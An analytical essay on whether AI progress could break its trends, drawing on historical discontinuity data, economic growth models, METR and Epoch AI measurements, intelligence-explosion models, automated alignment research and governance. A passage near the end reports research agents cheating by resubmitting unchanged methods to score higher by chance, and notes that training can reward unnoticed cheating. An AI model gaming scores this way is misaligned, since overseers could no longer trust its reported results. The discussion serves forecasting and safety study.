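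AI Impacts ignored breaks of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". It called a break "robust" if Katja Grace, one of the main authors, judged that it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. The 38 trends contained 88 breaks of ten years or more, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14, since one event can break several trends. Twelve trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust break.

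| Year | Event | Measure | Break, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | Altitude | 227 |
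| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) looks at how these breaks came about. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but they couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, sixteen years of gains in speed affected the record all at once. The ballistic missile crossed a similar threshold, and Grace thinks anyone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

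AI has thresholds of this kind too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore make long tasks practical.

Nuclear weapons and the new superconductor depended on surprises in basic science, but the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun did not. Both were extreme machines that somebody paid to build and that turned out to have little practical value. The ship ran at a loss for years, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Breaks were most common in measures of a single product feature, such as size or height. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 breaks of ten years or more per measure for the 16 product features it studied, but only 0.7 for the other 22 measures. This is a reason to be careful with a spectacular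 score on one AI test that few users care about.

### The measure and the curve

Whether a technology broke its trend depends on the measure used. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a huge break in energy per weight, which matters when a bomber has to carry the weapon. Cost matters more for a government's budget, and AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though it had little evidence.

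The size of the break also depends on which curve the researcher fits to the earlier data. On the rounded figures above, the power of explosives had quadrupled in a thousand years. If that growth was exponential, the nuclear jump equaled about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate, fairly close to AI Impacts' more careful estimate of 7,000. If the growth was linear, the jump equaled about three million years of progress.

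Warships show that the curve can even decide whether there was a break. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of ship had eleven breaks of between ten and a hundred years, and its displacement had six. These figures assume linear or exponential growth, but the ships grew more like a hyperbola:

$$\text{size} = \frac{A}{T - t}$$

Here $t$ is the year and $A$ is a constant. The size rises towards infinity as $t$ approaches $T$. Compared with this kind of growth, neither measure shows a break of more than ten years. The Great Eastern, a civilian ship that AI Impacts compared with the naval trend, would have been 11 or 13 years early instead of about 400.

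However, the hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s. Grace reports that, by many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for another forty years. The curve that made past ships least surprising gave an absurd forecast, so a good fit to past data is not enough reason to extend a curve.

Some inventions changed the rate of progress without a clear jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. At the new rate, output grew about 25-fold over two centuries, when it would have grown about fourfold at the old one. AI Impacts had only one figure for every fifty or hundred years, so it couldn't identify a robust break when the press was invented. The rate changed even more for land speed records. They had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year and then rose by 164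 a year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet no single record was ten years ahead of the overall linear trend.

Jumps in a technological trend often come with a change in its rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterwards.

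### From 32% to a base rate

AI Impacts deliberately looked for technologies that seemed likely to have broken their trends, so its 32% figure is not the chance that a technology picked at random will do so. The researchers therefore call their results a loose upper bound. They add that they followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed breaks, which would have lowered the figure.

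The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about sudden progress. Sempere judged that 19 had a break, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the breaks were "big", or 24% of the list. Sempere assumed that closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, which leaves four technologies in 50, or 8%. The assumption is reasonable, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies and found large, robust breaks in three.

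Sempere's survey has a fairer sample but weaker measurements. AI Impacts collected numbers for every trend, while Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia article. Someone interested in sudden progress may also be too quick to see it. The two results are still compatible, since 8% is well below AI Impacts' upper bound.

A forecast also needs a time period. Sempere found that the first big break came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That is roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that has a big break at all. If about 10% of technologies ever have a large, robust break, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1% per year, or 1% over a decade. AI Impacts also found a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, though its average includes long ancient records with very few data points.

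Sempere raised the figures for AI to a 30% chance of ever having such a break and, if it does, a 2% chance each year, which gives about a 5.5% chance over ten years. Sempere said this adjustment came from forecasting experience, not a calculation.

This number should be lower for the jump many people fear, because that jump would have to come at a particular point, around the level of human ability, rather than at any time. But it should be higher for a break in any of the many AI abilities that could matter, including persuasion, hacking and research. If there were twenty independent abilities, each with a 0.1% chance of a break per year, the chance of at least one break in a decade would be about 18%.

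A deeper problem with applying these rates to AI is that the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so a fast-moving field needs an enormous jump to register. If a measure of AI ability doubles every four months, a ten-year break would require thirty extra doublings at once, a billionfold rise. AI Impacts found no break of ten years in its two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012. That is reassuring about centuries of progress arriving overnight, but it is weak evidence about jumps worth six months or two years of progress, which might be enough to overwhelm a regulator.

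### Growth of the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson looked for changes in world output instead of individual machines. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided human history into periods of roughly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth therefore became nearly 300 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. After a third transition of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

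Hanson thought this only weakly suggested a new mode within the next century. There have been only two transitions, and the pattern doesn't identify what would cause a third. It does provide some precedent for growth rates far outside living experience. A farmer in 1700 who predicted the next three hundred years from the previous five thousand would have been badly wrong.

Others have replaced the steps with a single hyperbola, in which the growth rate rises as the population or economy gets larger. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, which support more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth had peaked in the 1960s at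 about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%. David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a version with random variation to world output and got a median date of 2047 for output reaching infinity. Roodman took the result as evidence that very fast growth is possible, not as a literal forecast of infinite output.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the data can support these curves. The case for a hyperbola depends on estimates of population and output before modern times to show that growth was already accelerating steadily, and those estimates are often little better than guesses. Without them, the record fits one great acceleration around the Industrial Revolution just as well. If growth is hyperbolic, further acceleration is the default and the slowdown of recent decades is the exception. But if there was only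 one acceleration, a forecast of another needs a specific reason.

Garfinkel's criticism seems right to me as far as the ancient data go, but it leaves the Industrial Revolution itself intact.

The pace of economic growth has changed by a very large factor at least once, and we can't tell from economic data alone whether AI will change it again. Measurements of AI systems provide more direct evidence.

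### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled human. METR gives an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work alone. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

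Using an updated method, METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days for models released since 2023. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year and the second by about 6.9. On METR's older set of tasks, however, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks the agents attempt.

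*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and could not keep up that pace once it took a large share of their computing budget. Little evidence so far supports this prediction. METR published new results on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

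Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so a trend in those fields may not hold for choosing a research direction.

The measurements are also becoming less precise at the top of the range. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added longer tasks, but its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A sudden jump could be hard to recognise if most of the tasks were already too easy.

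Even when time horizons are measured precisely, equal proportional increases can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so the measure probably exaggerated their progress in those years. This can't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons were already above 30 minutes.

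### Epoch AI's capability index

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on this index and three other measures. The researchers fitted each curve to early data and checked how well it predicted later results, which guards against choosing a curve only because it fits past data.

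Three of the four measures had accelerated: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. A pair of straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but several smoothly accelerating curves fitted almost as well. In the two-line description, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

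By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from 6 points a year before them. AI Impacts' formula can be applied to Epoch's published scores. In June 2024 the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130.0. Twelve weeks later OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. The old trend, before rounding, was about 6.4 points a year, so the 6.6-point gain equaled slightly more than a year of progress at that rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks that passed leaves a break of about ten months. The uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone means the break could be anywhere from about three months to a year.

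AI Impacts would not have counted a ten-month break, but the change in slope had a much larger effect. If the old trend had continued, the best score in mid-September 2026 would have been about 145.5. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is about three years ahead of the old trend. Less than a quarter of the gap between the two trend lines appeared when reasoning models arrived, and the rest built up gradually because the new line is steeper.

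There was no sign of a second break by September. Epoch AI's newer trend, fitted to models released up to June 2026, predicted a score of about 165.8 for mid-September, almost exactly what GPT-6 Astra achieved. In mid-August the best score was still June's, about two points below the trend, and the new record closed that gap.

Faster progress has not given individual companies longer leads. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted slightly more than three months. Progress across the industry can therefore speed up while competition between companies gets closer.

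*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that no scale of AI capability has units of equal size. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but a point on an AI index might be a trivial gain at one level and a huge one at another. If so, a straight line on the index could correspond to a curve in real ability, and a change in slope might come from the scale rather than from AI progress.

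This objection weakens any precise claim that progress has become "twice as fast". It does less to weaken the claim that reasoning models brought something new, because the order of the scores can also support that claim. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the same reasoning training, in February 2025. Yet o1 scored 142.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. Stretching the scale would change the size of this difference but not which model scored higher.

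The date of the change is less certain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that progress on METR's measure accelerated by 40% in October. The evidence best supports a change in the slope of progress on checkable tasks sometime in 2024, with a modest jump at about the same time.

### A possible second acceleration at Anthropic

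Public scores may lag behind progress inside the laboratories. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research.

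If that is right, the slope has changed again, for the reason the discontinuity framing predicts. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Epoch AI's public scores offer a partial check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and then about 22 points a year until June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic was about five points below the industry trend in September 2025 and slightly above it by June, so more than a third of its gain over those months came from catching up with competitors. By mid-September 2026, when its best model scored 164, the average rate since September 2025 had fallen to about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times the rate before then.

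The industry-wide trend gives a clearer test. Epoch AI's trend line reaches a score of about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. A score above 176 would be good evidence that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic had reached public models. Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index on 4 November 2026, so a fair comparison would need either a score calculated with the old method or a trend recalculated with the new one.

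## Test an argument that AI is unprecedented

METR's finding that AI has begun to speed up AI research at Anthropic fits a prediction from 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

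Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.9994 further splits, but grows exponentially if the average is 1.0006. Yudkowsky thought AI might have a similar threshold, with little visible change before reaching it. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, described the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by how hard the system is to improve, and expected the system itself to supply more and more of the effort. He also thought one project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to decide the world's future alone. *AI 2027* described self-improvement within a company that has chips, staff and competitors, rather than in a single program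 rewriting itself.

These versions differ in detail but share five premises:

1. AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems.
2. Better systems speed up that research.
3. Further improvements do not get harder so quickly that the speed-up disappears.
4. The resulting systems can have large effects without waiting for institutions to adapt.
5. No earlier technology did this.

Someone who accepts all the claims about research on the list has a reason to expect AI capabilities to accelerate, but still needs the premise about institutions to conclude anything about society.

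The premise about precedent is easy to overstate. Toolmakers have long used lathes to make parts for better lathes, and chip engineers lay out new chips with software that runs on old ones. The loop between population and ideas that may explain hyperbolic growth is older still. But people did the inventing in all these cases, and nobody could copy an experienced engineer overnight. AI would be new to the extent that it replaces human inventors, so its novelty is a matter of degree.

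### How the feedback works

A simple model shows what the argument needs. Let $A$ be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow in proportion to $A$ raised to some power $s$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{s}$$

The constant $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $s$ reflects both how much more research better systems do and how much harder the remaining improvements are to find. Once capability has doubled, it grows $2^s$ times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice the gain, so each doubling takes $2^{1-s}$ times as long as the one before.

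| $s$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | Growth continues but keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | All later growth fits within about 7.7 years |

The figure of 7.7 is the rounded sum of the infinite series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.87). Nothing physical can double infinitely often in a finite time, so limits on energy, chips or software would stop the process at some point, though we can't work out that point from the model.

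It does suggest that Yudkowsky's threshold matters less in the short run than the reactor analogy implies. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 8.6 years with $s$ at 1.05 and 11.7 years with $s$ at 0.95. Only the first path ends in an explosion, but the two reach this point only about three years apart. Early data will rarely show which side of the threshold AI research is on, and someone forecasting only the next few years may not have to decide.

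### Do the returns fall too fast?

Researchers usually estimate a related number, $r$, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $s$ is above 1 exactly when $r$ is above 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a median of 1.2 for $r$ and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If researchers working in parallel never duplicated each other's efforts, each doubling of efficiency would take 0.89 times as long as the last at the median, 2.8 times as long at the low end, and 0.61 times as long at the high end. So the range includes both a rapid explosion and progress that quickly slows.

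More data of the same kind may not narrow the uncertainty about $r$ much. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates measure training efficiency, meaning how much computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. A company's supply of automated researchers also depends on how much computing it takes to run a trained model, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar there. Leaving out progress in running models probably makes estimates of $r$ too low.

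Another problem biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates come from, and some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the progress that researchers credit to software may therefore have depended on more chips, and would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

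Chips also matter because researchers need computing to test their ideas. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing for experiments start out equally important to research, and AI then provides ten times as much labour while the computing stays the same. If labour can't replace experiments at all, research gets no faster. If the elasticity is 0.5, research becomes 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could not make it more than twice as fast. If the elasticity is 1, research becomes 3.2 times as fast, and adding more labour could speed it up without limit.

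In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first empirical estimate of how well labour can substitute for computing at leading AI companies, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so AI self-improvement could accelerate without more chips. When they allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity of substitution was near zero, meaning that labour could barely replace computing. Their data on wages and research computing were thin, but more data alone would not settle which model is right, because that depends on how often researchers can learn what they need from a small experiment.

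*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways around the bottleneck, including predicting large results from small trials, running each experiment with fewer resources, and looking for advances that need no experiments. All are plausible, though human researchers already had good reason to look for them.

People can be a bottleneck too. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), progress lets AI do more research with each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The tasks depend on one another, so the slower ones limit the pace of research. In the strictest case, if people keep 10% of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can go at most ten times faster. To go further, AI has to take over part of the remaining 10%. The model leaves out the possible shortage of computing for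 experiments, so it can't settle the question Whitfill and Wu raised.

### Working backwards from Anthropic

METR's assessment is useful because it covers the whole research process. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined computing, staffing and unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times its old pace.

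The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated how much AI would have to help each researcher to double the pace of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through better software and more training compute, so if only software progress has accelerated, it must be two to three times as fast as before. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas are also running out faster than before, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

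Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their own work has sped up by a factor of about twelve. The match is limited evidence, because people judge their own speed-ups badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Cotra's estimate also depends on the assumption about experiments. Under Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model, a tenfold increase in labour would achieve almost nothing by itself. If METR is right about the cause, that is some evidence against the pessimistic model, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its computing for experiments or its AI systems chose better experiments.

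A single acceleration isn't enough to estimate $s$ either. In the model, the growth rate doubles after five doublings of capability if $s$ is 1.2, and after ten if it is 1.1. To estimate $s$, METR would have to count the doublings and subtract the growth that came from extra chips and staff. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which an outsider would most need to judge the extrapolation.

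### What automated researchers can do

Outsiders can examine in more detail the evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.

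For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, shared it with the other agents and tried again. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

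Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general ability. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts. But cheap repetition is a large part of what automation offers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

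Chen and colleagues also had one model improve a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. This resembles one turn of Good's loop, but the experiment aimed to improve behaviour rather than capability, and Sonnet could choose only the data, not the training method.

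Narayanan and Kapoor worried that AI research would herd around popular ideas. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. Chen's agents did herd. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. Their scores kept rising anyway, and agents that explored more widely did no better. When the researchers forced the agents to be original, the new method generalised much better for one failure and worse for another. Herding evidently doesn't prevent progress over two days on a well-defined problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of decades in which nearly everyone neglected neural networks.

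All these tasks came with a score, and AI systems do much worse at deciding what is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

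The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The human labels also had an advantage because, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *TASTE*, the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models apparently could not. Even the human standard is rather shaky, since the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion, and reached 77% only after discussion and the removal of uncertain and close cases.

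Other tests show that "research taste" is several skills. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for a fixed problem, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An AI system that needs fewer experiments partly avoids the computing bottleneck, so this result supports the discontinuity argument more directly than a high coding score would. Models' experimental skill, measured by computing saved, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before, but there was no break in the trend when skill was measured by final performance.

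Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers that researchers later wrote in four areas of computing. By contrast, it found that the AI systems were fairly good at finding the directions a field would take and worse at turning them into concrete approaches. But this benchmark rewards agreement with what people did next, so it would penalise an AI system for a good idea that nobody else had.

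Weak judgement about goals may not slow the loop much. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, observes that AI companies are automating one measurable capability task after another, while people still decide which measures matter. If those decisions make up 5% of the work, they limit the speed-up to a factor of twenty, which would still be enormous. The lack of judgement matters more for safety, where many of the important problems have no agreed score. Feedback can also be slower in safety, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, some harder failures may appear only in work that lasts days and take many long runs to observe reliably. Alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

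### Acting without institutions

The premise that AI does not have to wait for institutions is most convincing for AI companies themselves. The AI Futures Project notes that they are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI, and free to use their newest models immediately. The loop can therefore run for some time even if hospitals and ministries change nothing, so slow adoption elsewhere does not undermine the premises about research.

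Outside the companies, the premise is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on the road have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from how much data AI systems needed, and that future systems may need far less.

That answers the point about learning but not the one about proof. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a car company would need them to drive roughly 300 million miles without one. Cars that learn faster would still have to drive that far. Better simulations might persuade a regulator to accept less evidence, but the pace would then depend on how much the regulator trusts the simulations.

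### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, who also questioned the evidence for hyperbolic growth, spent several years examining the older arguments for AI catastrophe. He explained his doubts in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He supported more work on AI safety but thought philanthropists and people changing careers were relying on arguments that few sceptics had examined closely. Many of those arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on thought experiments about a "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than everything around it.

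Garfinkel expected a more gradual process, in which AI systems take over one task after another and become steadily more general. The first system able to do everything a person can would then appear in a world already full of powerful AI. By then, people would have seen smaller failures and begun to prepare, though he noted that people saw climate change coming and still handled it badly. He also doubted that machines would struggle to grasp human wishes that nobody can state precisely, since they had learned to recognise faces without anyone writing down what a face is.

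Garfinkel also criticised inferring which designs are likely from which are possible. Some writers argued that most possible goals would lead a powerful AI system to do harm, so a harmful system was the likely result. Garfinkel answered that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. Engineers don't choose designs at random, so a forecaster has to look at how they choose.

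Events since 2020 fit this critique fairly well. Capabilities have spread across tasks much as Garfinkel described, and language models understand ordinary requests well. Small failures have also appeared early. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. However, an AI system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. Training is also a selection process that can favour cheating if cheating earns a higher score and nobody notices.

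Gradual progress is less reassuring if each doubling takes less time than the last. If $s$ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. People would still see small failures before large ones, but with less time between them. Garfinkel's critique is therefore strongest against the brain-in-a-box scenario and weaker against *AI 2027*, which has many systems, visible warnings and no sudden jump.

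### From fast to ungovernable

A process can grow very quickly and still be controlled, but advocates of the discontinuity framing often go straight from "AI will improve very quickly" to "nobody will be able to control it". Fermi's reactor is a counterexample. Its reaction grew exponentially, but the team could stop it with cadmium rods. It doubled only about every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge seconds late, and Fermi kept the reaction in the range where it could not grow without them. He had calculated beforehand when it would become self-sustaining. The physicists could manage the growth because they understood the reaction and had installed the rods first.

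The best reply is that AI companies have no such calculation. Estimates of $r$ still run from well below 1 to well above it, and companies may not agree on when they have passed a danger threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automation is plausibly the cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

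Outsiders gained access and measured the acceleration, which counts against the "ungovernable" claim. But their inspection took eleven weeks, long enough for about a fifth of a year's progress at the old pace, or about two fifths of that same year's progress at twice the pace. Whether governance can keep up depends on how quickly people can measure, decide and enforce compared with how long a doubling takes.

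### Evidence that novelty leaves in place

Even if nothing like automated AI research has happened before, most of what it depends on has a history. Chip factories take years to build, power stations need permits, companies poach each other's staff, and governments have long handled dangerous secrets, sometimes well and sometimes badly. A forecaster can use all of this without claiming that AI is just like electricity. To assess Bostrom's idea that one project might pull far ahead, a forecaster can check how long leads between AI companies have lasted, which has recently been about three months at most on Epoch AI's index.

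The strongest objection is that these records come from a world in which humans did the research, and the same facts may have different consequences when progress is faster. A three-month lead makes a company's systems about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's if capability doubles every year, but twice as capable if it doubles every three months. The history of leads is still informative, but drawing conclusions about power from it requires a model of how leads work under faster progress.

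Automated researchers could speed up chip design much more easily than factory construction or the installation of machines. So it makes sense to check what caused each past constraint. If it was a shortage of skilled labour, cheap AI labour may remove the constraint. The historical record is a better guide to constraints caused by physics, ownership or law.

### A society that reacts

People respond to the changes they see as AI improves, although a scenario is easier to write if the rest of the world carries on as before. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. DW11 (2026), in *DW11's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders signed, though no chief executive did. Mowshowitz (2026),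 in *AI #197*, reported that, after recent advances in cryptography, American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to codes that can resist quantum computers.

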